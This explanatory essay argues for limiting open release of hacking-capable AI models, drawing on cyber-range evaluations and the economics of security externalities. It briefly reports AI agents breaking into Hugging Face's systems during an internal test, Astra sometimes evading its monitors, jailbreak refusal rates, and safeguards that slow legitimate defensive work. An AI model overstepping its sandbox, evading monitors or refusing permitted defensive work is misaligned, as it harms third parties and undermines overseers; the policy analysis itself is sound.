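# Cybersecurity externalities of widely available AI, and the case for limiting open release

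## AI models that can hack, and the ways of giving people access to them

Some AI models can find security flaws in software and write code that exploits them. Software makers and security teams want these models so they can fix flaws before attackers find them. Criminals and hostile states want them for break-ins. A developer that has trained such a model therefore has to decide who can use it: its own staff, a few partners, the users of an online service, or everyone, through a download. Much of the resulting harm can fall on people who had no part in that decision, such as patients whose hospital postpones their operations because an intruder has locked its computers.

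The dispute is mostly about whether developers should let anyone download their models. A model is "open-weight" when its developer publishes its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. Anyone can then copy, run and modify the model. The case for limiting such releases uses some security terms, and it depends on how the forms of access differ in practice and on what the models can now do.

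### Flaws, exploits and patches

Suppose a clinic lets patients read their test results on a website, and the address of each page ends in the patient's record number. A patient who changes the last digit sees a stranger's results, because the software doesn't check who is asking. This is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets someone do what its owner did not permit. A short program that runs through all the record numbers and saves every page is an exploit, which is working code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. Until the maker of the website software learns of the flaw, it is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. The fix is called a patch, and it protects the clinic only once someone has installed it.

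An engineer fixing a program and a thief trying to steal records from it both need to know that a security check is missing. Engineers also use exploits to prove that a flaw is real, show how bad it is, and test whether a patch works. Practitioners therefore call tools that find or exploit flaws dual-use.

The same holds when a model searches for flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that during one of the company's own tests, GPT-6 Astra found two zero-days and used them to attack V8, the component that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI began reporting both flaws to the software's maintainers, whereas an attacker with the same output would have kept them secret.

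Richard Horne, chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), expects AI to make flaws easier, faster and cheaper to find and exploit. According to Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*, he also thinks the longer-term effect could be positive if technology suppliers use the tools themselves. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, similarly says that defenders can have a model check their code before they put it into service.

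### Four forms of access

The forms of access differ in how much control the developer keeps afterwards. For access by partners and the public, the table shows the usual case, in which the model runs on the developer's own computers.

| Form of access | What the developer can monitor | What it can change | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | All use, by staff and by automated agents | Everything, including further training | The model itself |
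| Selected partners | Each partner's requests and the model's answers | Safeguards and terms, partner by partner | A partner's access, but no exploit the partner already holds |
| Hosted public service | Requests, answers and use of tools, by account | Safeguards for everyone or for one account | An account or the whole service, but no code that users have saved |
| Downloadable weights | Only what users choose to report | Future versions | Nothing that anyone has copied |

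Internal use carries the least risk of misuse by outsiders, but a model can still do damage before any customer uses it. OpenAI was running agents (models that act over many steps with tools) on an internal test of hacking skill called ExploitGym when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists its later safeguards for Astra, which include encrypting the stored model and requiring it to pass an alignment check before staff may use it.

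Giving access only to selected partners lets a developer make a strong model available for defensive work while still knowing who every user is. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to participants in its Project Glasswing. A developer can also combine different forms of access. OpenAI released Astra widely in September 2026 but reserved advanced security work for a small group of testers. It planned to follow this with a wider programme for defenders, called Daybreak Blue.

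The developer of a hosted public service has to tell strangers' honest requests from dishonest ones, and it uses several layers of safeguards to do so. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse disallowed requests, runs classifiers (smaller programs that flag suspicious exchanges), looks for abuse afterwards, and applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky. On the company's own set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a refusal, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The other layers have to catch the rest. OpenAI warns that the safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security, and that at launch they would cause more friction than it ultimately intends. Monitoring can also fail. In tests where OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded.

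Once a model's weights are public, anyone who downloads them can strip out the safeguards, pass copies on and run the model on private machines, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, calls the resulting risk of misuse persistent and irreversible. The same features attract honest users, who can keep sensitive data in house, adapt the model, pay less, and build on something that no supplier can alter or shut down. For example, a hospital's security team has good reason to prefer a download if it does not want to send its network plans to an American company.

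### What the models can do

AISI has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023, when the best models could complete tasks suited to an apprentice with less than a year's experience. AISI found that models began in 2025 to complete tasks that typically require ten or more years of experience. Those tasks were single exercises, though, and a real break-in takes dozens of linked steps across many machines.

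To measure that, AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with four subnets (separate sections) and about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, faces no active defenders, and isn't penalized for setting off alarms.

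In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*; the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also solved AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", an attack on an industrial control system that no earlier model had solved.

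AISI concluded from the April result that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it a way in. But the scores were still rising when the runs hit their limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). An attacker could probably have got a better result by spending more on tokens, without any extra skill.

The developers of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview also made different choices about access to models of similar strength. When AISI published its GPT-5.5 results, the programmer Simon Willison noted that the institute had found the model comparable to Mythos, but that GPT-5.5 was generally available (Willison, 2026). The comparison slightly overstates GPT-5.5's relative strength. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, some early tests used an internal version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, but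 the Glasswing participants received a much stronger version.

The Decoder reported that by the summer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were completing nearly all of "The Last Ones", and that the exercise was becoming less useful for telling the best models apart.

OpenAI's own classification moved as well. On 7 August it announced, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in the unreleased Astra. On 1 September it made the designation, its first at that level. Under OpenAI's internal risk rules a model is Critical for cyber if it meets either of two conditions:

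- it can find zero-days of every severity and build working exploits for them, in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human intervention; or
- it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

The evidence included a complete attack on a hardened browser, in which opening a single file let the model run commands on the victim's machine, and another attack that went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. These are a company's findings about its own product, but an outside evaluator, the security firm Irregular, also found improvement, with more room for further improvement. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success on hard challenges against real software and hardware rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for Astra, and neither model solved a challenge in the "Elite" class.

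The newest result dates from 1 December 2026. Because "The Last Ones" had a planted route for the attacker to find, AISI built a tougher network, "Zero Energy", with stronger controls and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

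The models had to recover the administrator's credentials for the network's research section, and they started with no login at all. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra at 15.4 hours and $168. The caveats are substantial:

- A faulty router setting let the models reach protected internal services from the start, which AISI had not intended.
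- Automated protection was running on the machines, but no security team was watching, and AISI had turned off one important Windows defence for technical reasons.
- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards.

Because no security team was defending the network, the test is limited evidence about whether AI could break into a well-run bank. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks unaided. The model's safeguards were also disabled, which makes the test a poor guide to what customers of OpenAI's public service could do. It is a rather good guide to what people could do with a downloadable model of equal skill, since they could remove the safeguards themselves.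 Haigh expects open models with skills comparable to Astra's during 2027.

### The argument for limiting open release

The argument relies heavily on two terms from economics. An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who did not take part in it. An interaction is negative-sum when the losers lose more than the winners gain. If a thief sells a clinic's records for a small sum, while the clinic pays for an investigation and thousands of patients lose their privacy, the theft is negative-sum. The patients' loss is also an externality of whatever decision gave the thief the hacking tool.

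With these in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. A model that is good enough at hacking lets some people carry out attacks that they could not otherwise have carried out, or makes such attacks much cheaper.
2. If a developer publishes the weights, some of those people will get the model, and nobody can then monitor their use of it or take it back.
3. Much of the harm from their attacks falls on people who had no part in the release, so neither the developer nor the attacker has to count it.
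4. The attacks are mostly negative-sum, so the attackers' gains do not make up for the harm.
5. Defenders gain from the download too, but many fixes reach the systems at risk too late for those gains to outweigh the harm.
6. A narrower form of access would keep most of the benefit to defenders, and would keep attackers from an equally good model for long enough to matter.
7. When a release harms others more than it helps, and a narrower form of access would do better, the developer ought to choose the narrower form.
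8. So developers should limit the open release of such models.

Limiting open release can mean delaying it by a few months or refusing it permanently. The conclusion covers only models that are good enough at hacking for the first premise to hold, so it doesn't apply to an open-weight model that cannot break into a poorly maintained web server.

The case for limiting open release depends on nearly all of its premises. Powerful models might help attackers, and bystanders might suffer for it, but open release could still be the better policy if the same models let defenders fix flaws faster than attackers exploited them. Even if a release did more harm than good, withholding the model would achieve little if attackers could get an equivalent one from another developer a few weeks later.

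The tests of 2026 bear mainly on the first premise. The NCSC had already judged it highly likely that the spread of AI tools would enable more states and private groups to break into systems. "Zero Energy" makes that easier to believe but doesn't settle the size of the effect. AISI measured what the models did alone, not how much they would help a human attacker. Attackers also have other tools, so the relevant measure is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what they could already do. The fifth and sixth premises depend on how fast hospitals install patches and how long a criminal group would wait for a substitute, which a simulated network can't show.

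## How one person's access becomes another person's loss

The argument for limiting open release relies on two claims from economics. Much of the harm from attacks falls on people who had no say in the release, and attackers gain less than their victims lose. Economists and security engineers studied both claims long before any AI model could hack, and some of their findings complicate the argument.

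### When the guard is not the victim

*The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) argues that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design does. Systems are especially likely to fail when the person guarding them is not the one who suffers when they fail.

Anderson and Moore use bank fraud as an example. When an American customer disputed a cash withdrawal, the bank had to refund the money or show that the customer was cheating. British banks could generally avoid this by saying that their cash machines were secure, so a customer who complained must be mistaken or lying. Yet the British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute this to moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. They argue that bank staff grew careless because they knew nobody would take complaints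 seriously.

Around 2000, a typical virus used the home computers it infected to flood the website of a company such as Microsoft. A computer's owner might well pay $20 to stop a virus from wiping his own disk, but he had little reason to spend the same to protect Microsoft. Anderson and Moore compare insecure computers to air pollution and traffic congestion, because the people who connect them to the internet don't bear the full consequences.

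Buyers could in principle correct some of this by paying more for secure products, but they mostly can't tell which products are secure. Anderson and Moore illustrate the problem with an example from the economist George Akerlof. A town has 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who can't tell them apart might offer $1,500. At that price the owners of good cars won't sell, so only bad cars remain on the market and the price falls towards $1,000. The software market works in much the same way. A clinic has no reason to pay extra for security it can't measure, so the software maker has little reason to delay a product to test it. The patients, whose records are at stake, don't choose the software.

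### Weakest links and free riders

How much one careless party can hurt the others depends on how their efforts combine. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, distinguishes three cases, which he illustrates with the walls of a city:

- **Total effort:** the citizens build one wall together, and its strength depends on the sum of their work.
- **Weakest link:** the wall varies in height, and its lowest point decides whether the city falls.
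- **Best shot:** the city has several walls, and only the highest one matters.

Writing secure code is a weakest-link problem because one careless programmer can introduce a vulnerability, while testing the finished code for flaws is closer to a total-effort problem, where the result depends on everyone's combined work.

The total-effort case produces free riding. Suppose ten firms build their products on the same free software library. A serious flaw in it would cost each firm 100, and there is a 10% chance of one this year. An audit costing 30 would reduce that chance to 1%. The audit would save each firm 9 on average, so no firm will pay for it alone, although the ten firms together would save 90.

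Varian makes the same point in general terms. Let *x* be a firm's effort, *c* the cost of each unit of effort, *v* the value to the firm of a working system, and *P* the probability that the system works. The firm's expected payoff is *Pv* − *cx*. It adds effort until the expected benefit of the last unit equals its cost, or *vP′* = *c*, where *P′* is the probability that unit adds. The best amount of effort for the group is higher because it counts the system's value to every firm, so effort should continue until (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + …)*P′* = *c*. In equilibrium, the firm with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others free ride. Adding more identical firms raises the ideal amount of effort but not the actual amount.

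In the weakest-link case, Varian finds that identical firms choose the right level of effort, provided they settle on the best of several possible outcomes. Each firm has a reason to match the others but gains nothing by doing more. When firms differ, the one with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level of security for all of them. A small clinic with one part-time technician could limit the security of every hospital that shares its records system. Larger groups also tend to have a worse weakest link, so these systems become less reliable as they grow.

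So shared risk does not always lead to too little security. It depends on the technology and on how alike the parties are.

### How a careless neighbour discourages precaution

Varian's firms all contribute to one defence, but more often each firm guards its own premises and can still suffer from another firm's lapse. Kunreuther and Heal (2002) study this problem in *Interdependent Security*, starting with airlines. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but it also loads bags from other airlines and has no time to screen them again. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 came aboard this way. Someone checked it in at Malta, and it reached the aircraft in London via Frankfurt.

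In their numerical example, two identical airlines each decide whether to install screening at a cost of 185. An airline that doesn't screen has a 20% chance of a disaster from its own bags. Each airline also faces a 10% chance of a disaster from the other's bags if the other doesn't screen. These chances are far higher than real ones, to keep the sums easy. A disaster costs 1,000, and a second bomb on the same aircraft adds nothing to the loss. The table gives the expected cost to each airline.

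| | B screens | B does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| **A screens** | A: 185, B: 185 | A: 285, B: 200 |
| **A does not screen** | A: 200, B: 285 | A: 280, B: 280 |

If B screens, A will screen too, because spending 185 avoids an expected loss of 200. If B doesn't screen, screening is worth only 180 to A, because in a tenth of cases a bag from B would destroy the aircraft anyway. That is less than the cost of 185, so A doesn't screen either.

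This leaves two stable outcomes, which economists call Nash equilibria because no airline gains by changing course alone. Either both airlines screen and pay 185 each, or neither does and each expects to lose 280. If *p* is the chance of a disaster from an airline's own bags, *q* is the chance of a disaster from its neighbour's bags, *L* is the loss and *c* is the cost of screening, then both outcomes are stable whenever *c* lies between *pL*(1 − *q*) and *pL*, here between 180 and 200.

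The externality is visible in the airlines' combined expected costs, which are 560 if neither screens, 485 if one does and 370 if both do. An airline that starts screening alone reduces the combined cost by 75 but raises its own by 5, so it won't start.

If screening costs 185, each airline only needs to be confident that the other will screen. If it costs 250, that confidence isn't enough. Both airlines would still be better off if both screened, at 250 each, than if neither did, at 280 each. But if B screens, A can save 50 by not screening, and the same is true for B. So neither screens, even if both promise to. They would screen only if something changed the costs, such as liability or a fine.

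Computer networks can be much worse than airlines in this respect, because a bomb explodes once, whereas a virus on one machine can infect all the others. Kunreuther and Heal show that when nobody else on a network of *n* computers has taken precautions, protecting your own machine is worth *pL*(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹. With the numbers above, that is 180 on a network of two, about 77 on a network of ten and about 1 on a network of fifty, and the value approaches zero as the network grows. With ten airlines, screening is still worth about 181, since a dangerous bag can go to only one of the other airlines.

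The formula also implies that AI tools for attackers can either raise or lower the value of protection. They raise it by making break-ins more likely (a higher *p*) and lower it by making it easier to move from one machine to the next (a higher *q*). If both chances double, protection is worth 320 instead of 180 in the two-firm case, but only about 54 instead of 77 on the network of ten, even though attacks have become more common. Both effects are plausible, because the models that AISI tested in "The Last Ones" had to move between machines as well as exploit them.

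I would not read the zero as a prediction, and firms obviously do buy security.

The model assumes identical parties, full information, and a network in which any infected machine can reach any other. Kunreuther and Heal relax the last assumption when they discuss fires in blocks of flats. A fire usually damages only the floors near it, so a resident's sprinkler keeps most of its value even if many neighbours further up are careless. Companies get a similar benefit from dividing their networks into separate sections.

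*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) extends this line of work to cyber attacks that use AI agents. In its model, firms that can infect one another spend too little on prevention, and the shortfall grows the further a breach at one firm can spread. The paper also adds a risk that the airlines don't face. When many firms depend on the same AI model, one flaw can hit all of them at once, and adding more firms doesn't dilute that risk. The paper is preliminary, and its numbers are illustrative. It supports the claim that the incentive problem carries over to AI, but it doesn't measure the problem's size.

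### Removing a threat or sending it next door

In the airline model the danger doesn't react to anyone's precautions. Thieves do react, and this can reverse the externality.

Kunreuther and Heal give the example of a burglar who picks one of ten identical houses at random, so each has a 10% chance of being burgled. If one owner fits an alarm and puts up a sign, the burglar picks from the other nine, and the chance for each of them rises to about 11%. The alarm protects its owner partly by raising the neighbours' risk. The economist Richard Zeckhauser told them that he once fitted a fake alarm, a panel with a little red light, and that he still believed it had worked after he installed a real one. If the fake worked by sending burglars to other houses, it made the street as a whole no safer.

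A hidden device such as LoJack works the other way. LoJack is a small radio transmitter concealed in a car, which police can switch on after a theft to find the vehicle. The car carries no sticker, so thieves can't tell which cars have one. Installing it therefore doesn't make that particular car less likely to attract a thief, and any fall in thefts benefits car owners in general. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1997) uses LoJack to study how one person's precaution affects strangers.

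The effect they found was large. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) summarises the numbers:

- Police recovered 95% of stolen cars with LoJack, against roughly 60% of stolen cars overall.
- The average loss per theft was about $1,000 with LoJack and $4,000 without.
- In central cities, every three LoJacks prevented about one theft a year.
- The owner and the insurer received less than 10% of the total benefit.

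After LoJack arrived, auto theft fell by 50% in Boston and 35% in Newark. Police also used the signals to find "chop shops", where thieves break up cars for parts, and closed 53 in Los Angeles. Buyers kept so little of the benefit that far too few people bought the device. Kunreuther and Heal, citing the same research, report that in high-crime areas the benefit to society of an extra LoJack was as much as 15 times its cost.

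Some of the decline in car theft in Boston and other cities may have had causes other than LoJack. Carmakers began fitting better security to high-risk models in the late 1980s, at about the time LoJack was spreading. *The great American car crime decline* (Farrell, 2025) reports that vehicle theft in the United States fell by 80% between 1990 and 2020, and that electronic immobilisers cut thefts by 80% relative to a matched control group. The argument for hidden protection doesn't depend on exactly how much of the decline LoJack caused.

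In Mexico, thieves could know which cars had the tracker, because Ford installed LoJack in certain new models in some states and advertised the fact. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) found that the theft risk for those cars fell by 48%, but that 18% of the reduction reappeared as thefts of the same models in states without the service. So LoJack, which had protected other people's cars in Boston, put some at greater risk in Mexico. On these figures, though, most of the prevented thefts did not move to the unprotected Fords, so visible protection still benefited society.

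Some computer defences also protect other people, while others can divert attacks to them. When the maintainers of a shared library fix a flaw, every system that installs the fix loses the flaw. When a clinic adds a stricter login page, an extortion gang may try the clinic down the road instead. Silent logging that helps police identify the gang is closer to LoJack, a hidden tracker for stolen cars, because the gang can't tell which clinics have it and an arrest protects all of them.

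If a firm uses an AI model to avoid an attack and the attacker then hits another firm, society gains much less than the first firm does. Finding a flaw in widely used code, by contrast, is worth more to society than the finder's own savings. Reports from satisfied users would therefore overstate the benefit of an AI release in the first case and understate it in the second.

Diversion also depends on attackers having to choose between targets. A burglar can enter only one house at a time, but someone running many copies of an AI agent might attack every clinic on a list. A clinic's defences would then stop diverting attacks to its neighbours, and the clinic would lose the protection of having neighbours that are easier to attack. The easier attacks become, the stronger the case should be for defences that remove threats rather than divert them.

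### What criminals earn and what crime costs

Computer crime is usually negative-sum because criminals gain nothing from much of the harm they cause. When a gang extorts a clinic, the ransom is a transfer, but the gang gains nothing from the clinic's lost week of work or its neighbours' extra spending on security.

The UK Ministry of Defence asked for a careful count after sceptics complained that earlier studies had exaggerated the problem. Anderson, Barton and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, responded by separating direct losses, indirect losses and the cost of defence. They also separated three kinds of crime, which differ a great deal:

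| Kind of crime | Direct cost to a typical citizen, per year | Indirect and defence costs |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional offences now committed online, such as tax and welfare fraud | Low hundreds of pounds, euros or dollars | Much lower relative to the direct cost |
| Frauds that computers have changed | A few pounds, euros or dollars | Roughly what the criminals earn |
| New computer crimes | Tens of pence or cents | Perhaps ten times what the criminals earn |

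In 2010, a botnet, or network of hijacked computers, sent a third of the world's spam and earned its owners about $2.7 million. Worldwide spending on spam prevention probably exceeded $1 billion. If a third of that spending is attributed to this botnet, defenders spent more than $120 for every dollar its owners earned. That figure is an average, and closing the botnet would not have saved a third of the money, because firms would have kept their filters.

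Another botnet, Grum, gives an even more lopsided ratio. MIT Technology Review's *No One Knows How Much Cybercrime Really Costs* (2016) reports that Grum earned nearly $3 million a year while sending almost 20% of the world's spam. Researchers at Microsoft and Google put the worldwide cost of spam, such as filtering and storage, at $20 billion a year. A fifth of that is $4 billion, or over $1,300 for every dollar Grum earned. The two estimates of the cost of spam differ by a factor of about twenty, so neither ratio deserves much trust, but in both the criminals' income is very small compared with the costs.

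The Cambridge-led team concluded that society should spend less on antivirus software and more on policing the internet, as *Phys.org* reported in *How much does cybercrime cost?* (2012). A 2019 follow-up, *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, found that about half of all property crime had moved online, but its broad picture and advice were much the same.

These figures predate AI models that can carry out attacks, and the ratio of victims' losses to criminals' gains varies by crime. Spam causes losses far larger than what spammers earn, while welfare fraud is closer to a transfer, in which the fraudster gains much of what the state loses. If AI mainly increases fraud, the losses could be large without exceeding criminals' gains by as much as they do with spam.

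### One tool and a hundred firms

An invented example shows how releasing an AI tool to the public can leave every firm that uses it worse off. The tool is used by 100 firms, which gain 10 each, or 1,000 in total. Attackers also use it and gain 300. They do 1,200 of damage to the firms and cause them to spend another 400 on security. Each firm bears an equal share, 12 in damage and 4 in spending, so it ends up 6 worse off.

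A firm that uses the tool ends up at 10 − 12 − 4 = −6. A firm that declines it still suffers the attacks and pays for the extra security, but without the benefit of 10, so it ends up at −16. Every firm therefore uses the tool, even though all of them end up worse off than before the release.

This resembles the airlines' problem at a screening cost of 250, except that the firms can't all gain by changing their own behaviour, as the airlines could. If all 100 firms refused the tool, the attackers would still have it and each firm would be at −16. The developer's decision to release the tool hurt the firms, but once it has been released, using it is the right choice for each firm and for all of them together.

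A tool's popularity is therefore poor evidence that releasing it was a good idea. After the release, each firm would pay up to 10 for the tool. If the developer charged 3, it would collect 300 from a hundred willing customers, and each of them would end up at −9. A free tool with many downloads could do the same harm.

The firms break even when damage falls to 600, since 1,000 − 600 − 400 = 0. They would also break even if damage stayed at 1,200 but half of it fell on patients and customers who never used the tool. A survey of the firms would then find no complaint, even though the outsiders had lost 600.

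These sums must count only the damage the release adds. If attackers would have done 700 of the 1,200 with other tools anyway, the release adds only 500, and the firms gain 100 in total after the extra security spending.

### Negative-sum attacks and harmful releases

It takes more evidence to show that releasing the tool does more harm than good than to show that these attacks destroy more than attackers gain, though people often infer one from the other. In the table, only the damage changes. Attackers still gain 300, firms still gain 1,000 from using the tool, and security still costs an extra 400.

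| Damage | Attacks alone | Firms' total | Total including attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | −1,300 | −600 | −300 |
| 900 | −1,000 | −300 | 0 |
| 600 | −700 | 0 | +300 |
| 400 | −500 | +200 | +500 |

The attacks are negative-sum in every row. In the last row, the firms still benefit from the release because their ordinary use of the tool is worth more than the damage plus the cost of extra security.

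Email is a real example of this. Spam is one of the most wasteful crimes, on the figures above, but few people would conclude that the inventors of email should not have released it. The waste is a reason to filter spam and prosecute spammers. Anyone arguing against email itself would have to show that the waste exceeds everything people gain from email.

The fourth premise of the argument for limiting open release is that attacks are mostly negative-sum. If so, a defender of open release can't claim that attackers' profits cancel out victims' losses. But the premise doesn't show that those losses exceed the benefits to honest users.

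### Whether the thieves' gain counts

The last two columns of the table give opposite results when damage is between 600 and 900. In that range the firms lose, but the attackers gain more than that, so the total is positive. Whether the release was harmful then depends on whether the attackers' gain of 300 should be counted.

The case for counting an attacker's gain is that attackers are people too, and a sum meant to cover everyone's welfare should include theirs. A poor man who steals from a rich company may gain more in wellbeing than the company's shareholders lose. Leaving out his gain also treats a pure transfer and the destruction of property as equally bad, which they aren't.

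The case against counting stolen money as a benefit starts from the fact that the victims never agreed to the exchange. Counting it would also make a tool look better the more profitable it made theft, which is a strange feature for a standard of responsible release. In economic terms, the 300 is a true gain only if it is what remains after the attackers' own costs. If anyone can download the tool, more people will take up crime until the newest thief earns little more than he could have earned honestly. Time and equipment that produce nothing but theft would then use up much of the 300.

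Who the attackers are also matters. Many people would want to count what a dissident gains by breaking into a censor's server, even though he is technically an attacker. An extortion gang has a much weaker claim to having its gains counted.

The more cautious approach to a release decision is to report the total both with and without the criminals' gains, and to say which figure the conclusion depends on. The choice hardly matters for spam, because the criminals' income is tiny compared with the cost. It matters more for fraud, where the thief may keep much of what the victim loses. Even then, a developer would have trouble justifying a release to the victims by counting the thieves' profits as a benefit.

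## Whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same tool

The example of the hundred firms used a preset figure for the damage from attacks. In practice, the damage depends on how much a tool helps attackers get in and how much it helps defenders keep them out, and a public release helps both at once. The case for limiting open release depends on much of the help to defenders coming too late. A few simple models show when that is likely, although their long-run results differ.

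### What the balance measures

The offence-defence balance compares the harm done by a unit of attacking effort with the harm prevented by a unit of defensive effort. The term comes from the study of war, where an old rule of thumb says an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to break through. Many people believe attackers have the advantage in computing. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, found no consensus on this, and notes that people use the term differently. Some compare spending, while others compare damage or ask how far a weak state can threaten a strong one. Spending alone is hard to measure, since estimates of the cost of an offensive operation differ by a factor of about a million.

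*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that the balance can shift when both sides simply do more of what they were already doing. Older definitions also treat the balance as a fixed ratio, so that if $3 million of attack just overcomes $1 million of defence, $6 million should just overcome $2 million. But a wall along half a border is nearly useless, because the attacker can walk round it, so a wall along the whole border is worth far more than twice as much. Better tools for finding flaws are roughly equivalent to more effort on both sides, because they let both search more code.

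### Ten flaws and two searchers

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the idea to the hunt for zero-days. A program contains *N* flaws. The attacker searches with effort *A* and the defender with effort *D*, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none are left. The two sides search independently, and nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. The defender fixes whatever it finds, so the attacker keeps only the flaws that the defender missed. The expected number is

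min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of all flaws that the defender missed. The table shows the result for a program with ten flaws when both sides make the same effort.

| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender missed | Zero-days the attacker keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
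| 3 | 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 30% | 2.1 |
| 9 | 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both put little effort into finding flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so the attacker can use nearly everything it finds. More effort on both sides gives the attacker more zero-days, up to a peak where each side finds half the flaws. Beyond that point, the defender has already fixed most of the flaws the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern OD-scaling, because extra investment favours offence at first and defence later.

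The effort needed for an attack follows the same pattern. To expect one zero-day, an attacker needs an effort of about 1.1 against a defender whose effort is 1. Against a defender's effort of 5, the attacker needs only 2, so the defender has to put in two and a half times as much effort. Against 9, the attacker needs 10. If the defender's effort exceeds 9, the attacker will find fewer than one zero-day on average, however much it searches.

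A better tool could therefore help either side, depending on how thoroughly people have already searched the code. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies the result to "trailing-edge" organisations, those with weak defences. Software that only a few clinics use and nobody has audited probably belongs near the top of the table, where giving everyone a better tool helps the attacker.

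Garfinkel and Dafoe use missiles fired at a warship as an example of a contest that does not end in the defender's favour. Suppose the ship fires one interceptor at each missile, a fifth of the interceptors miss, and every missile that gets through hits. Ten missiles then produce two hits and a hundred produce twenty, so the attacker keeps gaining as both sides escalate. The defender would eventually win only if it could fill the sky with interceptors, which would get in each other's way.

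Defence wins in the long run only if the defender can cover every point of attack and the covered points withstand attack. The ten-flaw model meets the second condition by assuming that a flaw becomes useless to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it. Real defenders face a patch delay, the time between discovering a vulnerability and installing the fix on the systems at risk.

### A race for one flaw

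Suppose neither side knows about a certain flaw. The attacker finds it at a rate *a* of 0.05 a month and the defender at a rate *d* of 0.10 a month, so the defender is twice as fast. The patch delay *L* is three months. These numbers are invented for illustration. The defender is safe if it finds the flaw first and the attacker then fails to find it before the fix is in place:

*P*(safe) = [*d* / (*a* + *d*)] × exp(−*aL*)

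The defender finds the flaw first with probability 0.10/0.15, or 67%. The attacker then fails to find it for three months with probability exp(−0.15), or 86%. The probability that both happen is 57%.

Now suppose AI makes both searches ten times faster. The defender is still twice as fast as the attacker, so the defender still finds the flaw first 67% of the time. But the attacker can now search as much in three months as it could in thirty months before, so the chance that it finds nothing in three months drops to 22%, and the defender's overall chance of being safe falls to 15%.

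| | Original speed, 3-month delay | Ten times faster, 3-month delay | Ten times faster, 0.3-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the defender is safe | 57% | 15% | 57% |
| Average time the attacker holds a usable flaw | 4.5 months | 2.3 months | 0.45 months |

The chance of safety returns to 57% only if the patch delay also falls tenfold, to about nine days. But even with the old delay, the attacker has a usable flaw for about half as long on average, counting the races the attacker loses as zero.

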